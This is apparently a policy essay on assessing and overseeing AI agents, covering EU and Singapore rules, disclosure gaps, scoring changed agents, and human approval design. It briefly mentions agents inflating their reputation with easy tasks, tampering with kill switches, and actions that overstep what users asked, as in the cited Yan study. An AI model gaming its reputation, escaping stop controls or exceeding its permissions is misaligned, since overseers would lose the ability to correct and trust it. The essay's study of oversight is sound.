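Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, regard agency as independent of intelligence and criticize agent benchmarks for mixing the two. They say agency consists of how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. They propose adjusting an agent's behaviour by finding the patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to each of these, and building "sliders" to turn them up or down.

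They have not yet tested the sliders. An experiment could turn down an agent's persistence and then give the agent the same tasks with the same tools. If it succeeded less often, as seems likely on tasks that take several attempts, the persistence slider would have reduced the agent's control over outcomes as well as its agency. Regulators could still use the slider, but they couldn't assume that a less persistent agent would be just as useful.

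A spending limit is easier to vary on its own. If the company lowers the payments agent's limit from $2 million to $10,000, the agent keeps its model, instructions and range of tasks, but the most it can lose in one payment falls by 99.5%. Its autonomy stays the same if staff handle the larger invoices themselves, but falls if the agent still prepares those payments and the accountant approves them.

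## Who should assess an agent's efficacy?

The staff who set a payments agent's spending limit know how much it can pay, but they probably don't know how often its model misreads an invoice. The model's developer may have measured such errors, but has no way of knowing that one customer lets its agent pay out $2 million at a time. An assessor needs both the spending limit and the error rate to score the agent's efficacy, but different companies hold them.

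### Five parties and one hiring agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to help hire shop staff. A model developer trained the agent's language model. An agent builder put the model in a scaffold and sells the result as a general office assistant. A tool provider supplies the recruitment database the assistant connects to, which can also email applicants. The retailer is the deployer, and its recruiters are the users.

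| Party | What it can observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, and requests to the model if it hosts the model itself | The model's skills and what it refuses to do |
| Agent builder | The scaffold, the default settings and perhaps usage logs | Prompts, memory and approval steps |
| Tool provider | Each command that reaches the database | Which commands the database accepts |
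| Retailer | The agent's job, its permissions and the number of applicants | The agent's purpose and access |
| Recruiters | The agent's replies and some of its mistakes | Their instructions, and whether they follow its advice |

The tool provider might see 400 rejection emails go out without knowing whether a recruiter approved them. The applicant may be the first person to notice a wrongful rejection, but has no control over any part of the system.

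Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that assessments at the model stage cannot cover all of an agent's risks. Some risks arise only when the model runs with a particular scaffold and tools in a particular setting.

One company may fill several of these roles. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting where it works. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure them. These customers can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't anticipate everything they will use the agents for.

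### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most of the assessment to providers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Deployers have the lighter duties of following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and monitoring it.

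A deployer can have these duties without understanding the technology. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the European Commission's November guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, under which a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for using a system and for how they use it. Taking that responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control", so the retailer can be a deployer even if it can't inspect the model.

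The high-risk duties have not started yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Under the Code of Practice for the most capable models, developers should consider affordances.

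The AI Act has no special category for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, and describes the Commission's thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

For uses on the sensitive list, a system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, which is a poor guide to its efficacy. An assistant that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can't send an email. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the high-risk duties normally wouldn't apply to the payments agent, despite its $2 million limit. A regulator could not get efficacy scores for powerful agents just by enforcing these rules.

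General-purpose products are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, would treat these products as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines are not strictly binding (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, *AI Act Update*, 2026), but they will influence regulators.

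### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties in three ways, according to the text of the Act in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

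The hiring agent could fall under the third rule. If the builder's materials consistently exclude hiring but the retailer uses the assistant to rank applicants, the retailer replaces the builder as the provider of the system, which is now high-risk.

A builder in this position must usually help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The retailer would then have to assess an agent it doesn't fully understand, with no right under this article to the builder's help. Builders have an incentive to exclude high-risk uses, because doing so may spare them both the high-risk duties and the duty to cooperate.

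The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the suppliers of its tools and components on what information and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so if the retailer adds an open-source email tool, the tool's author doesn't have to explain how it works.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later feeds it attendance records and performance reviews to choose staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably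 be substantial modifications.

He finds other cases less clear. The retailer might lower the score that applicants need to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions in June 2026, when Schnurr's paper appeared. (The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support, although he is solely responsible for its views.)

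A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but EU product guidance allows the provider to reuse tests of anything the change didn't affect. A provider can also avoid some reassessments by planning for many possible changes at the start, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. For example, a provider could include a future email tool in the first assessment, but would then need to test the agent with that tool before any customer had asked for it.

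Companies may also choose changes that look smaller. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might alter a model's behaviour through prompts instead of further training, so that it can argue the modification wasn't substantial. Either method could have the same effect on applicants.

### Responsibility in Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary guidance, mainly for the organizations that use them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework made specifically for agentic AI.

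Under this approach, the retailer would assess the hiring agent whether or not it had changed the agent's purpose. The builder's involvement would not excuse the retailer, because Singapore's framework lists an outside provider or operator among the factors that make failures more likely. The same advice covers the payments agent, since the framework's risk factors don't depend on a list of sensitive purposes.

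Guidance can't compel anyone to share information. A large bank might obtain a model developer's test results by making them a condition of its contract, but a small retailer probably couldn't. The EU's duty to cooperate would help the retailer more, at least where the builder hasn't excluded high-risk uses.

### What agent developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index shows how little a deployer or auditor can learn from public documents. The researchers used language models with search tools to find 95 candidate products, then checked the list against other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. To qualify, a product had to meet criteria for agency and prominence, be publicly available, suit general tasks, and be usable without programming skills. The 30 products that qualified were 12 chat applications, 13 platforms for business tasks, and 5 agents that operate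 a browser or device.

Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 products, 1,350 entries in all. Each researcher covered the same topics for every product, so one person judged all the safety testing, for example. A second researcher reviewed each entry, and they settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They used only public information available by the end of 2025 and did not test the agents themselves. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

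The Index documented third-party testing for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It found no information about such testing for 23 agents and no internal safety results for 25. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than for the model inside it.

Developers that publish no test results may still have tested their agents privately or shared results with customers under contract. But a retailer choosing between products can't compare results it hasn't seen.

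The Index has eight safety entries for each agent. These were blank 66% of the time for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat applications. Customers of business platforms therefore have less public safety information, even though they often have more to decide, such as the agent's tools and approval steps.

### Developers, deployers or auditors

Assessment by the agent's builder costs the least, because all its customers can use the results. Suppose a full assessment costs $40,000, of which $30,000 pays for testing the model with its tools and $10,000 for studying the customer's own setting. If 1,000 customers each do everything, the total is $40 million. If the builder does the shared part once, the total is:

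$30,000 + 1,000 × $10,000 = $10.03 million

Developers can also fix the problems they find. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably in the model than in each product that uses it.

Builders and model developers profit from a reassuring score, yet the EU's draft guidelines rely on providers to classify their own systems, according to a report by Pinsent Masons. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice requires some separation of roles within the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Having one employee manage a risk and another check the work is sensible, but both depend on the same company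 for their salaries.

Deployers know more about the consequences. The retailer knows how many people apply, and it can withdraw the agent's access to email the same day it finds a problem. But few retailers employ anyone who can test a language model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that owning a deployed system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it can't control, which is a good reason not to leave the whole assessment to the retailer.

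A deployer's conflict of interest depends on who would suffer from a mistake. If the payments agent sends money to the wrong supplier, the company loses its own money, so it has good reason to want an accurate score. If the hiring agent rejects good applicants, those applicants bear much of the harm, while the retailer saves on recruiters' time.

Independent auditors don't profit from selling or using the agent. They could also apply the same rules to every company, including the rule for where an agent's environment ends, so efficacy scores would be easier to compare. The Code of Practice already gives outside evaluators a role in assessing the most capable models.

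Auditors are expensive because they have to learn how each system works. They also depend on the company to show them everything relevant. If the company chooses and pays them, they may be lenient to keep its business. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random and charging companies a standard fee, though companies would pass some of the cost on to customers.

The builder and the deployer could reasonably split the assessment along the two components of efficacy. The builder would test how much control the agent has with each set of tools, and the deployer would describe the environment and the number of people affected. Auditors would check the combined score for agents that appear powerful and for a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, a company could avoid an audit by giving its agent a low score.

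All three would need a shared record of what the agent is connected to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes such an inventory as the provider's most basic task. It would cover the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The hiring agent's builder could list the commands the agent can send, but would need the retailer to add who receives the emails.

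### When to redo a profile

An agentic profile can become wrong as soon as somebody changes the agent. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends reviewing an agent's legal classification after any change to its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. An efficacy score should be reviewed after at least the same changes. It should also be reviewed when a safeguard is removed or the agent gets a new model, since a new model may use the same access more effectively.

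New memory can make an agent riskier even though it gives the agent no new action. If the hiring agent remembers earlier decisions, a mistake about one applicant can affect the next hundred. Its behaviour may also drift without anyone changing a setting. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU's requirements if nobody can trace such drift. The AI Act does allow a system to keep learning after release if the changes stay within limits the provider set and assessed in advance.

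The number of users changes every day, so a builder needs a numerical threshold for when growth in users warrants a new assessment. If each efficacy level represents ten times as much impact as the one below, and impact grows in proportion to users, a tenfold rise in users raises efficacy by one level. A threefold rise raises it by about half a level, because log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48. A builder could therefore redo the profile whenever the number of users has tripled since the last assessment.

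Changes to other systems can also affect an agent's efficacy. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update to the first system could make the second less reliable, so the hospital would need to review both, even though only one provider had changed its product.

Assessors should compare an agent with the version that last had a full assessment, not just with the previous version. Suppose the retailer lets the hiring agent reject ten applicants a day without review, and raises the limit by 20% each month. No single increase looks important, but after a year the limit is almost nine times as high (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9).

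### When a changed agent is a different agent

If the retailer replaces the hiring agent's model, adds a tool and erases its memory, it isn't obvious whether the result is still the same agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave this question open, but EU law gives partial answers. A high-risk system counts as a new system after a substantial modification. For general-purpose models, the test in the Commission's guidelines is based on the computing power used for the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold for a new model is one third of the computing power used to train the original.

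Computing power is a poor test of how much a modification changes what an agent can do. Letting the hiring agent send rejections takes no training, yet it greatly increases what the agent can do to applicants. A round of training that used a lot of computing power but improved only the model's Finnish might make no difference to a retailer in Spain. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also points out that the Act doesn't clearly define where a model ends. It proposes definitions of models and systems, but doesn't try to say how large a modification must be to create a new model.

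Whether a changed agent counts as a new one can also depend on why someone is asking. An efficacy score should expire when the agent gains an important power, which is a reason to treat it as a new agent. But an investigator needs the agent's history, and the retailer shouldn't be able to erase a record of wrongful rejections by installing a new model and renaming the agent.

One solution is to give each deployment a permanent identity and each configuration a version number. The efficacy score would belong to the version, while the incident record would stay with the deployment and show the version running at the time of each incident. If 1,000 retailers used the same assistant, each retailer's deployment would have its own identity and score, because their permissions and applicants differ. The builder's version number would still link them, so a serious fault at one retailer could prompt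 a check at the other 999.

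## How efficacy scores could set human oversight

A company that has an up-to-date efficacy score for its agent still has to decide how closely people should supervise it. The usual principle is that oversight should rise with the consequences of the agent's actions. Someone can correct a mislabelled support ticket whenever they notice it, but a person should probably review a $2 million payment before the agent sends it.

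Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies this principle to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to stop the system, decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automatic system's output.

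Article 14 doesn't specify how much oversight a given risk requires. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it wouldn't normally cover the payments agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend matching oversight to both autonomy and efficacy. An agent with restricted autonomy (A.1) may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one (A.4) may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Agents that act in the physical world need comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments, and those at E.5 need the most rigorous oversight. The preprint doesn't list measures for each efficacy level or explain what to do when the two scores imply different levels of oversight. For example, a highly autonomous agent on a practice exchange would need continuous monitoring because of its autonomy but only basic controls because of its efficacy. Basic controls seem enough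 here, since a mistake would harm nobody.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have a more exact version of the principle in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. They consider how severe an accident would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, whether those people could avoid it, and how often the accident would happen without protection. From this they derive a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how reliable the protection must be. For protections that rarely have to act, the levels are:

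| Level | Allowed chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The basic calculation is:

allowed chance of failure = tolerable accident rate ÷ accident rate without protection

Suppose a boiler would overheat dangerously once every ten years without a shut-off valve, and its operator will accept one explosion every 5,000 years. The valve can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

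A company could treat the accountant who approves payments as a protection of this kind. If the payments agent would send $2 million to the wrong supplier once a year, and the company could tolerate one such loss in 20 years, the accountant can miss at most one in 20 of these mistakes. An efficacy score helps with only part of this calculation, because it reflects how bad a mistake could be but not how often the agent makes one. Besides requiring the accountant's approval, the company has to know how often the accountant would catch a mistake.

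### Tiers for agents and tiers for actions

One approach is to assign the whole agent to a tier, as ARC does, and supervise everything it does at the level set for that tier. This is easy to audit, and it suits decisions a company makes once per agent, such as who may deploy it and how often to test it. But the payments agent spends most of its time reading invoices, and the company would have to supervise that reading as closely as the payments.

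The alternative is to set oversight action by action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It also required users to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

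*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also treats reversibility as a property of the task. It classes executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Agents could have standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent would get access only when a task required it and only until the task was finished, in some cases after a person had approved.

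Sorting actions into tiers one at a time can miss dangers that come from combining them. If an email assistant reads private mail and then loads a web page, each action looks harmless on its own. A company therefore has reason to use both methods. It can use the agent's overall score to decide how much to spend on supervision and testing, and the action tiers to decide where reviewers should focus.

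### Approvals, limits and ways to undo

Approval in advance is most useful for irreversible actions, which formal measures such as relative reachability can help identify. The agent software LangChain lets a reviewer approve, reject or edit a proposed action, so an accountant could correct the amount of a payment instead of blocking it.

People can review reversible actions afterwards, and a sample may be enough. Suppose an agent takes 9,920 reversible actions a day, 0.5% of them are faulty, and staff check a random 99. The chance that they find at least one faulty action is:

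1 − 0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 39%

After five days, the chance that sampling has detected a persistent fault is about 92%. Detecting a fault within about a week helps only if people can still undo actions that are a week old.

Limits on value and rate restrict the damage in the meantime. If the payments agent can make at most 20 payments a day of up to $10,000 each, and the company would notice a fault within three days, the agent can lose at most $600,000. This is true however badly the model behaves, as long as the agent can't change the limits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest value caps for agents that have not yet earned much trust, and automatic circuit breakers that would cancel an agent's access if its behaviour looked abnormal or its reputation suddenly dropped.

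They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, if a company raised the payments agent's cap after 1,000 correct payments of $50, it would have little evidence of how the agent handles large payments.

A stop button must also be out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Singapore's advice to run kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. It also describes IBM's "containment ladder", in which the company first slows an agent's tool calls or cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. A sudden stop can itself cause problems. If the payments agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the next run may pay it again. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group related actions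 so that people can reverse them together.

### The review workload

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, so the company would need more than 60 reviewers working eight-hour days. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. If the same share of the company's actions are irreversible and people review only those, they would have 80 actions to review, which would take four hours.

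The company needs software to pick out the 80 irreversible actions, and the software will make mistakes. If it misses 5% of those actions, four go through unreviewed each day. It may also flag reversible actions, which adds to the reviewers' work.

| What people review | Reviews per day | Hours per day | Irreversible actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Irreversible actions, identified perfectly | 80 | 4 | 0 |
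| Flagged actions, with 5% missed | 76 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Flagged actions, with 5% missed and 1% of reversible actions flagged | 175 | 8.8 | 4 |
| Flagged actions, with 14% missed and 4% of reversible actions flagged | 466 | 23.3 | 11 |

The error rates in the last row come from a test in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A language model used the descriptions of 120 tools to sort them by what they do, such as deleting or spending. When a simulated user banned one kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that perform it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The row is only a rough guide, because Yan chose many of the tools for being ambiguous and the test did not concern reversibility. But it suggests that a miss rate of 5% may be optimistic, and that reviewers can spend more time on false alarms than on irreversible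 actions.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, recommends treating validation as planned work with its own budget. Teams would also record review times and how often reviewers accept faulty output. A company that didn't do this might assign 466 reviews a day to someone with time for 160.

### Does human approval work?

Yan also tested how well people supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, oversaw a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model referred to them, including all seven that overstepped. The third group set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending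 or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, then decided on the actions those rules didn't settle.

| Group | Participants | Average prompts | Overstepping actions blocked | Overstepping actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

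Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% also approved the permanent deletion. Participants had nothing real at stake, so they might be more careful with their own files.

Companies often worry about approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Reserving approval for irreversible actions should reduce it. But in Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action and still approved more of the overstepping actions. The study shows that fewer requests don't guarantee careful decisions, though it doesn't refute approval fatigue, because eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone and the rules affected which requests these participants saw.

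In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people with more relevant skills, asking 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

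Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

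Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. More time may help people find defects, but part of the difference is probably time spent fixing them. If careful review of an irreversible action took 10.8 minutes, the 80 reviews would take 14.4 hours a day instead of four.

Seeing a failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, but a company could follow up with a cheap experiment. It could plant known mistakes among the requests that reviewers see, to measure how many they miss and perhaps to keep them attentive.

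Planted mistakes would also provide evidence from real workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

Suppose that in the workload example, four of the 80 irreversible actions each day are mistakes, the software misses 5% of them, and reviewers approve 40% of the mistakes they see, as in Yan's first group. On average, 0.2 mistakes a day never reach the reviewers, and the reviewers approve another 1.5. Perfect software would reduce the total only from 1.7 to 1.6, while reviewers who caught 90% of the mistakes they saw would reduce it to about 0.6. The company should therefore improve the reviews before the software.

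A reviewer who misses 40% of mistakes would not meet even SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508, which allows a protection to fail at most one time in ten. This is only a comparison, because the standard rates equipment, not people. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would still not meet that limit. Even if the two judged independently, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of mistakes would get past both.

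### When approvals lower the score that requires them

Any rule that bases approvals on the efficacy matrix score has a problem, because requiring approval can lower the score. If bank transfers are placed in the physical column, the payments agent falls from E.4 to E.3 when the accountant has to approve every payment.

If a regulator requires human approval for every agent at E.4 or above, the rule stops applying to the payments agent once the accountant starts approving its payments, because its score falls below E.4. If the company removes her, the score goes back up to E.4 and the rule applies again.

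The remedy is to score the agent twice. The company first scores it as if it were unsupervised and uses that score to decide what supervision it needs. The company then scores it with the supervision in place to check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The payments agent would stay at E.4 on the first score, so it would still need approval however well the accountant did her job. Engineers using IEC 61508 avoid the circle in the same way, by deriving the required reliability of a valve from the accident rate without the valve.

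A reasonable rule is for the first score to leave out only the supervision whose strength it will determine, and to count limits that other software enforces, such as the agent's spending limit, list of suppliers and other permissions. Without those limits, almost any agent could do enormous damage, so scores that ignored them wouldn't distinguish one agent from another. Under this rule, a company that cut the spending limit to $100 could justify fewer approvals, but it would have to score the agent again before raising the limit.

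The second score should depend on how well the supervision works. If each efficacy level represents ten times as much impact as the one below, the matrix's reduction of a full level is right only for an approval step that stops 90% of the harm. A step that stops 60% of the harm leaves 40%, so it should lower the score by about 0.4 of a level (log₁₀ 0.4 ≈ −0.4).

### Small actions that add up

Oversight based on the consequences of single actions can overlook harm that builds up over many actions. If an agent issues 10,000 refunds a day and overpays each by $5, the company loses $50,000 a day, though no single refund looks worth reviewing. An agent that needs approval above $10,000 could also make a $50,000 payment without approval by splitting it into five equal parts.

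A company can respond by limiting totals as well as single actions, for example with a daily maximum for each supplier. This works for money because payments are easy to add. It is harder with a hiring agent that is slightly unfair to older applicants, because any one rejection may look reasonable to a reviewer. The company would have to compare rejection rates across thousands of decisions. The principle still holds if "consequences" includes those of a long series of actions, but someone has to decide which totals to track.

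### Many copies of one agent

A score for one deployment can also understate the risk from many similar agents. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and a team with time for 80 reviews a day can handle it. If they all share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 fail on the same day and the team can't review them all.

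A company that runs many copies of an agent can score them as a group, limit their combined spending, and install updates on a few copies first. It can also use more than one model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among agents makes their failures more correlated. Using several models takes more work, since the company must test and maintain each one.

These replies don't work when the copies belong to different companies, because no single company controls them all. Reid and colleagues warn that whole populations of agents can fail in open environments. The developer of a shared model could pause a faulty update for everyone, but it may not know what each customer's agent can do. A regulator would need a record of which high-efficacy agents depend on the same model.

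### Actions too fast to review

Some agents act too quickly for anyone to approve what they do. If the executing trader places 100 orders a second, it places 18,000 during one three-minute review. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene.

Sometimes the company can slow the action down. A bank transfer is irreversible once the money has gone, but holding payments to new suppliers for a day gives staff time to cancel them. An agent that balances an electricity grid may have to respond within a second, so a delay would not work there. Its operator can instead install equipment that disconnects an overloaded line whatever the agent commands, and use a standard such as IEC 61508 to decide how reliable that equipment must be. A second AI model could also check actions as fast as the agent takes them, but it might make the same mistakes,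 particularly if both use the same underlying model.

People then set limits and test the agent in advance, which is harder than it sounds. In Yan's study, participants could settle questions ahead of time with "allow" or "never", but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An engineer who knows the grid would probably set firmer rules than a volunteer in an 11-minute study. If the engineer can't decide in advance which commands are safe, and there is no time to ask during operation, the operator shouldn't give the agent control of the grid.
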